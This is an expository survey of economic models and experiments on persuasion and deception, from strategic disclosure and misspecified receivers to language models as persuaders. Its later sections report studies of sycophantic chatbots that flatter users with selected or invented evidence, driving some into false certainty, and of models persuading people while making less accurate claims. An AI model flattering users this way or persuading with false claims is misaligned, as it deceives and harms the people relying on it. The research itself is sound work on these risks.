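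Linhares and Monte (2025), in *Strategic Obfuscation*, study a firm that chooses how hard its product is to understand. They too find that the choice depends on the consumer's prior and on what she stands to gain or lose. The firm may encourage her to learn a little, because this keeps its sales up while she still makes mistakes.

Jain and Whitmeyer (2019) find in *Competing to Persuade a Rationally Inattentive Agent* that when two senders compete, there is often an equilibrium in which the receiver gets the amount of information that is best for her.

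### Do people see through complexity?

All the readers in these models know how much they have missed, and they would also draw conclusions from a document's length. If sellers can choose between one line and 60 pages, and those with an exit fee choose 60 pages, a long document is a sign of a fee. A careful buyer would treat it as she treats silence, and sellers without a fee would keep their documents short.

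Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin had earlier found that receivers are not suspicious enough when senders withhold information. In the laboratory experiment in *Complex Disclosure* (2022), senders had to report their private information truthfully but could choose how complicated to make the report. They chose complicated reports more than half the time, and benefited because receivers made systematic mistakes in assessing them.

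Jin and her colleagues suggest two explanations. Receivers may not realise that senders complicate their reports on purpose, or they may overestimate their own ability to understand complicated reports. A warning about the sender's motives would help only with the first mistake. The customer who was sure she would have noticed the fee made the second, and she could have made it even if the seller had no motive to hide the fee.

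The senders in that experiment could not commit. According to Fréchette and colleagues, Geoffroy de Clippel and Kareen Rozen found in 2020 that senders also obscure verifiable evidence when they are fully committed. So publishing the sender's rule in advance doesn't seem to be enough to make him communicate clearly.

Vagueness works in a similar way. In *Spin Doctors*, an experiment by Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann (2021), senders profited from vague reports by fooling the less sophisticated receivers. A rule requiring precision made the reports easier to interpret but reduced the range of senders who disclosed anything.

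Outside the laboratory, complexity is weaker evidence of bad news, because some subjects are complicated. *Strategic complexity in disclosure* cites studies in which company managers write complex reports to hide things from investors, and others in which they write them to give more precise information. An investor who assumed the worst about every long annual report would often be wrong.

It can also be hard to tell an inattentive reader from one who reasons badly. De Clippel and Zhang observe that a rationally inattentive receiver seems to make errors of inference if one ignores the effort that attention takes. For example, a judge who reads half of her files, chosen at random, moves on average halfway from her prior to the correct posterior. Her average beliefs look just like the conservative judge's, but stronger evidence in a file she never opened wouldn't change her verdict in that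 case.

### True, complete and misleading

Sobel's definition of deception assumes that each message leads to one belief. A reader who may miss parts of a document can form different beliefs from it depending on what she misses, so we need something like her average belief to apply the definition.

Suppose a fund does charge an exit fee. A single line saying so would make either customer certain of the fee. The 60-page document also discloses the fee and contains no false statement, but a customer who knows that she skims gives the fee an average probability of 0.57 (she is certain a quarter of the time and at 3/7 otherwise). A customer who trusts her own reading averages only 0.25. Because the seller could have sent the single line, the complete document is deceptive for both customers by Sobel's standard.

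The first customer's belief has moved slightly from the prior of 0.5 towards the truth, while the second customer's has moved a long way in the wrong direction. The second customer would have been better off with no document, because she takes her failure to see a fee as proof that there isn't one.

The teacher's lesson is the opposite case. At a cost of 0.8, he tells the student something false about one in five of the true and false answers, and she does better in the exam than if he had told her the truth about all of them. A rule requiring every statement to be true and complete would forbid his lesson and permit the 60 pages.

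## What changes when the receiver is wrong or unsure about the sender?

A receiver can have a wrong model of the sender, just as the customer who trusted her own reading had a wrong model of herself. Or she may know only that the sender is one of several types. She can then still use Bayes' rule by giving each type a probability and learning about the sender and the state together. How well this protects her depends on the probability she first gave to the sender's true type.

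### Honest senders give the others cover

In the urn game without commitment, a sender who always wants a guess of red can't persuade the receiver. Suppose that a share $h$ of senders always name the true colour, the rest always say "red", and the receiver can't tell the two kinds apart. Together, the senders call a share $1-h$ of blue balls "red", so by the earlier formula (with $x=1-h$) her posterior after "red" reaches 1/2 once half of all senders are honest. From that point on, she guesses red whenever she hears "red", and the self-interested senders succeed with every ball. The honest senders supply enough truth to make "red" persuasive, which the prosecutor could do only through commitment.

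This doesn't hurt the receiver if she knows $h$. When three quarters of senders are honest, she guesses ten draws out of twelve right by listening, instead of eight, as with the scheme that mislabels one blue ball in four. But if she believes $h$ is 3/4 when it is really 1/4, she still guesses red after every "red" and gets only six right.

The receiver's doubt also hurts honest senders, because she discounts their good news. At $h=3/4$, a truthful "red" leaves her only 2/3 sure, whereas "blue" convinces her completely, since only honest senders say it. John Morgan and Phillip Stocken found a similar asymmetry in their 2003 model of stock analysts, whose interests may or may not match the investor's. Any doubt about the analyst's incentives rules out full revelation. An analyst with no conflict of interest can sometimes convey bad news effectively, but never good news.

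### Credulous receivers and inflated claims

The sender may be unsure about the receiver too. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, whose model of exaggeration came up earlier, also consider customers who believe whatever an adviser tells them.

Suppose the right investment for a customer is $4,000, and her adviser wants her to invest $800 more than the right amount. A share $q$ of customers are credulous and invest the figure he names. The others know how much he exaggerates and subtract it. He can't tell which kind he is talking to, and with the squared losses used earlier, he wants the average investment to be $800 too high. The careful customers invest exactly the right amount, so the credulous ones have to account for the whole excess. If he exaggerates by $k$, then $qk = 800$, or

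$$k = \frac{800}{q}.$$

The adviser misleads each credulous customer more when fewer of his customers are credulous. He recommends investing $5,600 when half of them are credulous, and $12,000 when only one in ten is. In the second case, a credulous customer invests three times what she should.

Careful customers benefit from the presence of credulous ones. If everyone were careful, the adviser could reveal only an interval, as in ordinary cheap talk. When some customers are credulous, the careful ones can learn the exact figure, but only if the scale has no upper limit. Otherwise, an adviser with a high figure could not exaggerate enough.

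### Credibility built up and then spent

When the same sender and receiver meet repeatedly, the receiver can judge the sender by his record. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, models a receiver who is unsure of the sender's motives. The sender becomes credible by providing accurate and valuable information, and Sobel works out when he gains by exploiting that reputation to mislead her. A sender whose interests oppose the receiver's benefits from his reputation only because she thinks he might share her interests.

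Pei (2023) considers senders who differ in how much they dislike lying. Senders prefer to imitate the ones who dislike it most, since receivers trust them more.

Ettinger and Jehiel (2016), in *An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust*, tested a game of this kind on students in Paris. Each pair played for 20 periods. In each period the state was equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the sender learned the state and announced 0 or 1. The receiver then chose a number between 0 and 1 and found out the true state. The receiver earned more the closer this number was to the state, and the sender earned more the further away it was. The fifth period counted five times as much as any other.

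One sender in five was a computer that always told the truth. The human senders had to lie in about half of the 20 periods but could choose which ones. Receivers knew all this but didn't know what the human senders wanted.

In equilibrium, about 15% of human senders should use the obvious tactic of telling the truth four times and then lying in the fifth period, and those who use it can't outnumber the computers. If all human senders used it, the receiver would learn nothing from four truths. She would still think there was an 80% chance that the sender was human, and she would bet against his fifth message. The tactic would then earn him 20 points over the first five periods, whereas a lie in the first period would earn him 300.

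In the experiment, 27.5% of human senders used this tactic. They made up 22% of all senders, so a receiver was more likely to be facing one of them than a computer. They earned 362 points over the first five periods, compared with 297 for senders who lied earlier, although the two groups should earn the same in equilibrium.

Ettinger and Jehiel's explanation is that most receivers had too simple a model of the sender. A receiver who knows that humans lie half the time may treat each of their messages as the toss of a coin. After four truths, she puts the probability that she is facing a computer at

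$$\frac{0.2}{0.2+0.8\times(1/2)^4} = 0.8,$$

and so the probability that the fifth message is a lie at only 0.1. Her arithmetic is correct, but she has missed that human senders save a lie for the period that matters most.

Among receivers who had heard four truths, 59% had become steadily more trusting and stayed trusting in the fifth period. They earned 627 points over the five periods. Another 24% had also become more trusting but turned cautious in the fifth, and they earned 701. A receiver who ignored every message and always chose 0.5 would have earned 675, more than the group that stayed trusting.

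The researchers can explain most of their results by assuming that three quarters of players reason in this coarse way. When they cut the share of computers to one in ten, equilibrium theory predicted that use of the tactic would fall to 7.5%, but it stayed at about 25%. Their other results are less clear. When the fifth period counted ten times as much as the others, 19% of humans used the tactic, close to the equilibrium prediction of 18%. When the game ended after the fifth period, only 5% did, which neither theory explains.

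In one version, the researchers told receivers that human senders wanted them to be wrong. At first this made no difference. The tactic earned 386 points in the first two rounds, compared with 278 for other strategies, but only 285 in the last three rounds. Knowing the sender's motive seems to have helped receivers only after some practice.

### A chatbot that agrees with its user

A sender can also mislead a receiver without wanting her to believe anything in particular. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models a chatbot that tends to support whatever its user has just said. The researchers want to explain why some people become very confident in outlandish beliefs after long conversations with chatbots.

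In their model the user is unsure about one fact, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In reality they are safe. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, which she draws at random from her current beliefs. If she is 60% sure that vaccines are safe, she says "safe" 60% of the time.
2. The bot privately receives two pieces of evidence, each of which points to the truth with probability 3/5.
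3. The bot reports one piece of evidence. With probability $1-\pi$ it picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully. With probability $\pi$ it gives whatever report best supports the opinion she has just stated, even if that report is false.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

She starts at even odds, and the conversation lasts 100 rounds. Chandra and colleagues call it a catastrophic delusional spiral if she ever becomes at least 99% sure of the false state. They simulated 10,000 conversations for each of eleven values of $\pi$ from 0 to 1.

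### The naive user

The first user believes that the bot is always impartial ($\pi=0$), so each report multiplies her odds by 3/2 in favor of the state it supports. If she hears 12 more reports for the false state than for the true one, her odds on the false state are about 130 to 1, a probability above 99%.

An impartial bot rarely takes her that far, because six in ten of its reports support the truth. With a flattering bot, the surer she is of the false state, the more often she voices it and the more often the bot supports it. A single false report at the start makes her 60% sure of the false state. Above that level, a bot that flatters half the time is more likely to support the false state than the true one.

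Chandra and colleagues also restrict the bot to true evidence, so it can flatter only by choosing which evidence to mention. When the user voices the false opinion, at least one of the two pieces of evidence supports that opinion 64% of the time. If the bot always flatters, the tipping point is now a belief of about 71%.

The model's settings imply roughly these chances of a catastrophic spiral for the naive user:

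| How often the bot flatters | It may invent evidence | It must report true evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Half the time | 31% | 6% |
| Always | 50% | 15% |

In the simulations, too, half of the users spiralled when the bot always flattered and could invent evidence. Even when the flattering bot had to tell the truth and $\pi$ was only 0.1, users spiralled significantly more often than with an impartial bot. Chandra and colleagues also tested a bot that made up evidence at random, regardless of what the user had said. It caused fewer spirals than the flattering bot at every $\pi$ above 0, so agreeing with the user does harm beyond that of the false reports.

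These results make a good case against relying on factual accuracy alone. They are weaker evidence that "ideal Bayesians" are vulnerable, because this user's model of the sender is misspecified, and a Bayesian is guaranteed not to lose by listening only if she knows the sender's rule. If her model can be wrong, Bayes' rule hardly restricts what she might come to believe. *Misspecified Bayesianism*, a working paper, shows that if there are finitely many states and her prior gives each a positive probability, almost any posterior is consistent with Bayes' rule and some wrong model of her signals.

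Someone who ignored the bot would reason worse than the naive user but would never spiral. The naive user is therefore not an upper bound on how robust real people could be, although Chandra and colleagues describe their ideal users that way.

Part of the disagreement is about terminology. Cognitive scientists often call a person rational if she updates correctly on the model she has. By that standard, someone new to chatbots can be rational and still be taken in by flattery, because she may have no reason to suspect it. When economists call a receiver Bayesian, they also mean that she knows how the sender behaves.

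### The informed user

The second user comes much closer to this standard. She knows exactly how the bot chooses its reports when it flatters and when it doesn't, but she doesn't know $\pi$. She starts with a uniform prior over its possible values and learns about $\pi$ and vaccines together.

On average, she learns well. If the bot nearly always flatters her, she notices that its reports follow her own opinions, discounts them, and stays near even odds. If it seldom flatters her, she learns that vaccines are safe. But some conversations still end in a catastrophic spiral. When the bot could invent evidence, spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial bot for $\pi$ from 0.1 to 0.5, and their rate declined from 0.6 upwards. When the bot had to report true evidence, the rate kept rising with $\pi$ and was significantly higher than with an impartial bot from 0.2 upwards. The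 truthful bot was more dangerous for this user, probably because selective truths are harder to recognise as flattery than inventions.

We can work out how large these rates could possibly be, which Chandra and colleagues don't do. Let $S$ be the set of all conversations that stop at the moment she first becomes 99% sure of the false state. She started at even odds, so she can reach 99% only if what she has heard is at least 99 times as likely in the false state as in the true one. (Her own opinions don't affect this ratio, because she draws them from beliefs she already has.) Adding up the probabilities of all these conversations gives

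$$\sum_{s\in S} P(s\mid \text{true state}) \;\le\; \frac{1}{99}\sum_{s\in S} P(s\mid \text{false state}) \;\le\; \frac{1}{99}.$$

The last step holds because the probabilities of different conversations can't add up to more than 1. So when vaccines are safe, the chance that she ever becomes 99% sure they are dangerous is at most 1/99, or about 1.01%, however long the conversation lasts and however cleverly the bot selects its evidence.

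The probabilities in this argument are averages over her prior about the bot, so the bound is an average too. Suppose she gave weight $w$ to the type of bot she is in fact talking to. That type contributes $w$ times its own spiral rate to the average, so

$$\text{its spiral rate} \;\le\; \frac{1}{99w}.$$

If she spreads her prior evenly over the eleven values of $\pi$ in the simulations, each has a weight of 1/11, and the rate at any one of them is at most 1/9, or about 11%. The rates can't all be that high, because their average can't exceed 1.01%. If her prior is spread evenly over every value between 0 and 1, no single value has any weight, but the bound still applies to ranges. The values from 0.1 to 0.5 have a combined weight of 0.4, so the average rate across them is at most about 2.5%.

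The paper's results fall well within these limits. According to PPC Land's *Always sycophantic chatbots deluded 50% of simulated users, MIT model finds*, the vertical axis of the graphs ends at 0.015 for informed users and 0.6 for naive users, so every rate plotted for informed users is 1.5% or less. With 10,000 conversations per setting, the standard error of a rate near 1% is about 0.1 percentage points, so an increase of only a few tenths of a point can be statistically significant.

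### How much of the claim stands

Chandra and colleagues compare the informed user to Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge, who also knows what the sender is doing and still makes mistakes. The comparison is fair, but the same argument limits how likely such mistakes are. If a state is false, the chance that a Bayesian ever reaches given odds in its favor is at most her prior odds divided by those odds. The judge starts at odds of 3 to 7 that the defendant is guilty and convicts at even odds, so the limit is 3/7, or about 43%, which is exactly the share of innocent defendants that the prosecutor's best scheme incriminates. For a receiver who starts at even odds and has to reach 99 to 1, the limit is about 1%.

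A sender can therefore often get a well-informed Bayesian to act on a doubtful belief, but can't often make her nearly certain of something false. Flattery does raise the informed user's risk for some values of $\pi$, as claimed. Chandra and colleagues argue that even slight increases matter when a product has a billion users. This is reasonable, but the number to multiply by a billion is the increase over an impartial bot, because an impartial bot would also leave a few unlucky users convinced of something false.

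Work that cites the paper can easily miss the difference between the two users. *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark for chatbots that encourage emotional attachment, cites it as showing that flattery can drive spirals "even in an ideally rational user" and that warnings are an insufficient safeguard, but doesn't mention how much lower the informed user's risk is. The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* distinguishes the two users and reports much lower rates for the informed one. Its headline calls the result a proof, although it comes from simulations. The article does note, however, that nobody knows how often such spirals happen to real users.

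The bound also suggests that a warning can protect a user by raising $w$, the weight she gives to her chatbot's true rule. If she thinks there is only one chance in a thousand that the bot behaves as it does, $1/(99w)$ is about 10, so the bound doesn't limit her risk. If a warning raises that weight to 10%, her risk is at most about 10%, and at 50% it is at most about 2%, even if she is wrong about everything else. The bound doesn't protect a user who expects open praise and never considers selective evidence. Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2019), in *Belief Convergence under Misspecified Learning*, show that in some settings where people learn slowly, even a vanishingly small error in their model can make learning fail badly.

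### Evidence from people

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested how people respond to evidence that an AI system has chosen to suit them. They gave 557 participants the numbers 2, 4 and 6 and asked them to find the rule behind the sequence, which was simply that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and how confident they were in it, and between rounds a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 showed them another sequence. The instructions to the chatbot varied between groups:

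| How the chatbot chose its sequences | Participants who found the rule | Change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Even numbers from a random list | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Someone who guessed "numbers that go up by two" might see 8, 10 and 12, which fit both her guess and the true rule. The chatbot in the third group resembled the bot restricted to true evidence. The chatbot without instructions had almost the same effect, which is more worrying because people normally use chatbots that way.

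Batista and Griffiths explain this with a model similar to the naive user's. Their chatbot generates examples as if the user's guess were true, and the user treats them as a fair sample. Each user becomes surer of her own guess, but on average users' beliefs get no closer to the truth. Their posteriors still average to their prior, as a Bayesian's should, so the test that compares the movement of beliefs with the fall in uncertainty would not detect the problem.

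The experiment supports the account of the naive user, but participants didn't know how the chatbot chose its sequences, so it can't show what a warning would do. It was also short, with a median time of 5.4 minutes, and little was at stake. Confidence rose by five points, but this was confidence about a number puzzle and far short of a delusion.

Records of real cases are closer to what Chandra and colleagues want to explain. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines the chatbot conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. In 37.5% of their messages, the chatbots claimed that the user or the user's ideas had grand significance, and they sometimes dismissed evidence against those ideas. Because all 19 people had reported harm, the logs can't show how often flattery leads to it. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore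 and colleagues (2026) fitted a model to the chat logs of people who showed delusional thinking. In the model, the user and chatbot influence each other, and this influence builds up and decays over time.

We can't tell from either set of logs whether these users reasoned well from a wrong model of the chatbot or reasoned badly. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026), which builds on Chandra and colleagues' work, models bad reasoning by giving its simulated user prior biases and a love of flattery.

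Two of the cases that Chandra and colleagues describe also point that way. Eugene Torres, an accountant, came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks came to believe he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Both eventually suspected their chatbots were flattering them but kept spiralling. Chandra and colleagues suggest that the informed user may explain such people, but she spirals in at most about one conversation in a hundred on average. If people who know about flattery spiral much more often than that, they are either giving too little weight to what they know or not updating as a Bayesian would. Studies that Chandra and colleagues cite suggest another possibility, which is that some people notice the flattery but accept it and even like it.

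## What if the sender also reasons better than the receiver?

A customer plans to keep her savings in a fund for 30 years, and she knows that it charges 1.5% of their value each year. Her adviser points out that the fee will take about 36% of what she would otherwise end up with. He may well change her mind, even though she could have worked out the figure from what she already knew.

In the standard models, a sender can't persuade a receiver by reasoning better than she does. She already sees everything that follows from the facts she has, so only a new fact can change her mind. This assumption leaves out much of what persuaders do. Lawyers argue over evidence that both sides have seen, analysts interpret share prices that anyone can look up, and campaigners pick a few facts from a long public record that together make their candidate look good. Such a sender may know nothing that the receiver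 couldn't find out, but he can still persuade her with an argument she hasn't thought of.

### Finding an argument and checking one

Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, treats the search for an argument as a computing problem. The sender has a list of facts $F_1,\dots,F_N$, each of which rules out some of the states that the receiver thinks possible. He wants her to give a claim $E$ a probability of at least $p$. The problem is to decide whether there is a selection $R$ of his facts for which

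$$\frac{\Pr\left(E\cap\bigcap_{i\in R}F_i\right)}{\Pr\left(\bigcap_{i\in R}F_i\right)} \ge p.$$

The left side is her probability for $E$ once she has crossed out every state that the selected facts exclude.

A small made-up case shows why the search can be hard. Suppose a customer can think of nine equally likely explanations for a fund's record. The fund is good in four of them (G1 to G4) and bad in five (B1 to B5). The salesman knows four facts:

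| Fact | Good explanation it rules out | Bad explanations it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | G1 | B1, B2 |
| 2 | G2 | B3, B4 |
| 3 | G3 | B2, B3 |
| 4 | G4 | B4 |

She starts with a probability of 4/9, or 44%, that the fund is good. Fact 1, 2 or 3 on its own would raise it to 50%, and fact 4 on its own would lower it slightly. Facts 1 and 2 together leave only G3, G4 and B5, which raises the probability to 67%. No other selection raises it above 50%, and all four facts together prove that the fund is bad. The salesman can't find the best pair by ranking the facts one at a time, because how much each one helps him depends on which others he mentions.

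With four facts he can simply try all 16 selections. With 30 facts there are more than a billion.

Wojtowicz proves that this problem is NP-complete, meaning that it is both in the class NP and NP-hard. A problem is in NP if anyone given a solution can check it quickly, in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. To check a solution here, the receiver only has to cross out the excluded states and divide. A problem is NP-hard if a quick method for solving it would also yield a quick method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found a quick method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

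The usual way to prove that a problem is NP-hard is to show that a known hard problem can be turned into it. In the table, the salesman needs facts that together rule out B1 to B4, but each fact also rules out a good explanation, so he needs as few as possible. This is the set-cover problem, the problem of deciding whether a given number of sets from a list can cover every item. With suitable probabilities for the explanations, any set-cover problem can be turned into a persuasion problem of this kind. A quick way to find persuasive selections would therefore also solve set cover quickly, and set cover is NP-complete.

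Wojtowicz's printed proof starts from a different covering problem and contains a mistake. In the cases it constructs, no fact counts against the sender's claim, so he could disclose everything and would have nothing to search for. The set-cover argument avoids this mistake, so the theorem still holds.

Wojtowicz argues that people can be persuaded even when all the information is public because checking an argument is easier than finding one. Someone can follow an argument she could never have found herself, much as a student can follow a proof she couldn't have discovered. He also thinks this difference explains why litigation and similar work have always needed so many skilled people.

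### How much a worst case tells us

NP-hardness means only that no quick method works for every list of facts, and many lists are easy. In Wojtowicz's example, each fact is a random draw from a bell-shaped distribution, and a sender who wants the receiver to think the distribution's average is high only has to report the highest draws. More generally, if the facts are independent of one another in each state, the sender can consider them one by one and mention those that favour his claim. He may also settle for a good argument when he can't find the best one.

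The theorem also doesn't show that computers will out-argue people, because the problem is as hard for a computer as for a lawyer. A computer can, however, try far more selections in the same time.

Checking also gives the receiver only limited protection. It is quick compared with the number of states, but 30 yes-or-no questions about a company give more than a billion states. The customer in the example can only check that facts 1 and 2 justify 67%. To discover that the fund is bad, she needs the facts the salesman left out. She could become suspicious if she thought about why he chose those two, as the receiver does in a disclosure game, but Wojtowicz's receiver infers nothing from his choice.

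### Supplying the interpretation

A sender can also persuade without choosing any facts. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019), in *Using Models to Persuade*, the sender and the receiver see the same data, and he offers her a story about how the data arose. A story $m$ gives the probability $\pi_m(h\mid\theta)$ of the observed history $h$ in each state $\theta$. She compares it with the story she would have used by default, $d$, and adopts his if it makes what happened at least as likely:

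$$\int \pi_m(h\mid\theta)\,d\mu_0(\theta) \;\ge\; \int \pi_d(h\mid\theta)\,d\mu_0(\theta).$$

The receiver then applies Bayes' rule using whichever story she has adopted. If that story is wrong, her model is misspecified, and she got it from the sender.

Suppose a trader has made three losing trades followed by three winning ones, and he wants a client's money. Before seeing his record, she thinks his success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the rate has been constant, the probability of this exact record is

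$$\int_0^1 \theta^3(1-\theta)^3\,d\theta = \frac{1}{140},$$

and she should give his next trade a 50% chance of winning. But he tells her that he changed his strategy after the third trade. On that story, the losses came from one success rate and the wins from another, each drawn from the same prior, and the probability of the record is

$$\int_0^1 (1-\theta)^3\,d\theta \times \int_0^1 \theta^3\,d\theta = \frac14\times\frac14 = \frac1{16}.$$

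His story fits almost nine times better than hers. She now counts only the three wins, so her forecast for the next trade rises to 80%.

He could have named other dates:

| Story | Probability of the record | Forecast for the next trade |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1/140 | 50% |
| Changed after trade 1 | 1/120 | 57% |
| Changed after trade 2 | 1/60 | 67% |
| Changed after trade 3 | 1/16 | 80% |
| Changed after trade 4 | 1/60 | 75% |
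| Changed after trade 5 | 1/120 | 67% |

The figure of 1/16 would be a fair measure of fit if he had announced the date before he started trading. He chose it after seeing the results, so a client who allowed for that would ask how well "the strategy changed at some point" explains the record. If all five dates were equally likely beforehand, the probability of the record is the average of the last five probabilities, which is 9/400, or about 1 in 44. That is only about three times the probability if the strategy never changed. She should also consider how common such changes are. Her forecast should be 69% if she thought beforehand that a change was as likely as not, and 56% if she gave it one chance in ten.

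A trader can nearly always find a date that fits. Six trades can produce 64 different sequences of wins and losses, and in 56 of them at least one date of change fits better than a constant rate. If his results were coin tosses, he would get one of these sequences seven times in eight. (In some of them the change is for the worse, and he would keep quiet about it.)

Schwartzstein and Sunderam's receiver does not account for the sender's freedom to choose the story after seeing the data. They defend this assumption by pointing out that social scientists, who know the danger, still struggle to correct for it.

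Schwartzstein and Sunderam find a possible example in Jim Collins's *Good to Great*, a bestselling business book from 2001. Collins picked 11 companies because their shares had done very well for 15 years after a long ordinary spell, then looked for what they had in common. Schwartzstein and Sunderam calculate that a change in the companies explained the 30 years of returns eight times better than a constant average return and good luck. Over nearly two more decades, the companies did slightly worse than the market. With those years included, the first explanation fits 25% worse than the second.

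### Stories that are too good to be true

The requirement of a good fit does limit the sender. In Bayes' rule, the probability of the data in any one state can't exceed 1, and his story must make the overall probability of the data at least as high as her default story does. So whatever he says,

$$\mu(\theta\mid h) \;\le\; \frac{\mu_0(\theta)}{\Pr(h\mid d)}.$$

In one of Schwartzstein and Sunderam's examples, an investor thinks that 20% of managed funds are good, and that good funds have a 75% chance of high returns in a year and bad funds 25%. She therefore expects high returns 35% of the time. A broker shows her a fund that had high returns last year. If he claims that only good funds have high returns, she rejects his story, because high returns would occur at most 20% of the time under it, so it explains last year's result less well than her own view. He does better by admitting that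 some bad funds have high returns too. The highest probability he can get her to assign to the fund being good is 20/35, or 57%, which is enough if she needs at least 50% to invest. If she had thought that only 10% of funds were good, the limit would be 33% and no story would persuade her to invest.

The limit is loose when the data are improbable under the receiver's default story. Any particular long sequence of random results is very improbable, so more data can loosen the limit. In simulations with coin tosses, Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that longer records help the sender and harm the receiver, even when the receiver also hears the true story.

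Competition between senders doesn't solve this problem. Suppose one sender wants the receiver to be optimistic, another wants her to be pessimistic, and she is open to any interpretation of the evidence. Whenever one sender's story moves her belief, the rival can replace it with a story that fits the evidence better and leaves her closer to her prior. Eventually she accepts a story in which the evidence was bound to occur whatever the state, so she learns nothing from it. The two lawyers with complementary payoffs led the judge to the truth because they controlled what evidence she would see, but opposing lawyers who only interpret evidence she has already seen can persuade her that it is uninformative.

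All of this assumes that the receiver adopts the best-fitting story. Schwartzstein and Sunderam cite psychological research suggesting that people like explanations that account for what they have seen, but they don't test their rule in an experiment. They find that their main conclusions still hold if the receiver averages the stories she hears instead of choosing one.

### Explaining only the good parts

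In *Strategic Interpretations* (Eliaz, Spiegler and Thysen, 2019), the sender chooses which parts of his own message to explain. The receiver can't interpret any part by herself, but his explanations are accurate.

We can apply their model to the prosecutor, who gets 60 convictions per 100 defendants from a Bayesian judge. Suppose each of his reports now has two parts, each reading "match" or "no match". For the 30 guilty defendants, both parts read "match". For 60 of the 70 innocent defendants, only one part reads "match", the first part for half of them and the second for the other half. For the remaining ten, both parts read "no match". In each case the prosecutor explains only one part, choosing one that reads "match" if he can.

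When he explains the first part, he truthfully tells the judge that it reads "match" for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 innocent ones. She concludes that guilt and innocence are equally likely and convicts. The same happens with the second part, so he gets 90 convictions. A judge who understood both parts would see that every mixed report comes from an innocent defendant.

With three parts, the prosecutor could get all 100 convicted, and he wouldn't need to commit to his scheme because every report would lead to a conviction. But the trick only helps him if enough judges fall for it. Eliaz and colleagues show that with two-part reports, he can do no better than his original scheme once at least half of judges understand everything.

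Receivers can sometimes benefit when the sender is the one who reasons badly. In Glazer and Rubinstein's *A Model of Persuasion with Boundedly Rational Agents* (2012), a listener publishes rules that a speaker's answers must satisfy, but can't check whether the answers are true. A speaker who reasoned perfectly would always pass by inventing suitable answers. The speaker in the model instead starts from the truth and changes only the answers that break a rule, so whether he finds a successful lie depends on how the rules guide him.

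In one of Glazer and Rubinstein's examples, a committee wants candidates with consistent preferences among three plans. It publishes four rules that some consistent rankings break. A consistent candidate whose ranking fails can use the rule he broke to find a ranking that passes. If a candidate who prefers a to b, b to c and c to a does the same, he ends up with a ranking that breaks another rule. The test works only because good lies are hard to invent. Glazer and Rubinstein assume that the speaker has no expert to help him, which may no longer be true of an applicant who can ask a capable language model.

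### Language models as persuaders

Language models can produce arguments on almost any subject within seconds, so they are a natural test of what happens when a sender is much better at arguing than the receiver. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 models, and rated it again. Unlike the flattering chatbots, these models were told to argue for a fixed position. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average.

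The researchers compared eight strategies. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points relative to a control group, compared with 8.3 points when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques well regarded by campaigners, such as appealing to the listener's own moral values, did worse than the basic prompt. Tailoring the conversation to personal information about the participant added less than half a point on average, although in theory a sender who can learn a receiver's threshold should have a large advantage.

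Training mattered more. Some models drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and a second model, trained on earlier conversations, selected the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points for open-source models. Using ten times as much computing power in a model's original training was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points.

Persuasive conversations contained many checkable claims, and pushing models to supply them seems to have made the models less accurate. An automated fact-checker rated 81% of 466,769 claims as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 62% when the prompt asked for facts and evidence, compared with 78% under the other prompts. But lying didn't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

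### Models against expert humans

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, put AI systems up against skilled people. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants, who didn't know whether their partner was human. In the first three, the outcome was again agreement with a policy, and the control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The table gives the effects in points on the 100-point scale:

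| Human persuaders | How many | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the positions, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. The last row compares them only with the AI systems in the same study, and by that comparison the gap was 6.0 points before coaching.

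The AI's lead disappeared when it had to write at roughly the debaters' length and speed. Debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took 95 seconds, while the unrestricted AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. With the restrictions, the AI did exactly as well as the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

So the experiments show that AI systems can find and write far more arguments than champion debaters in the same time, not that they reason better message for message. That is still a large advantage over a receiver who has to evaluate all the arguments. Across the different groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted the size of the effect very well. This is a correlation, however, and the slower AI not only wrote less but also wrote more slowly, which may have given its partners more time to think of objections.

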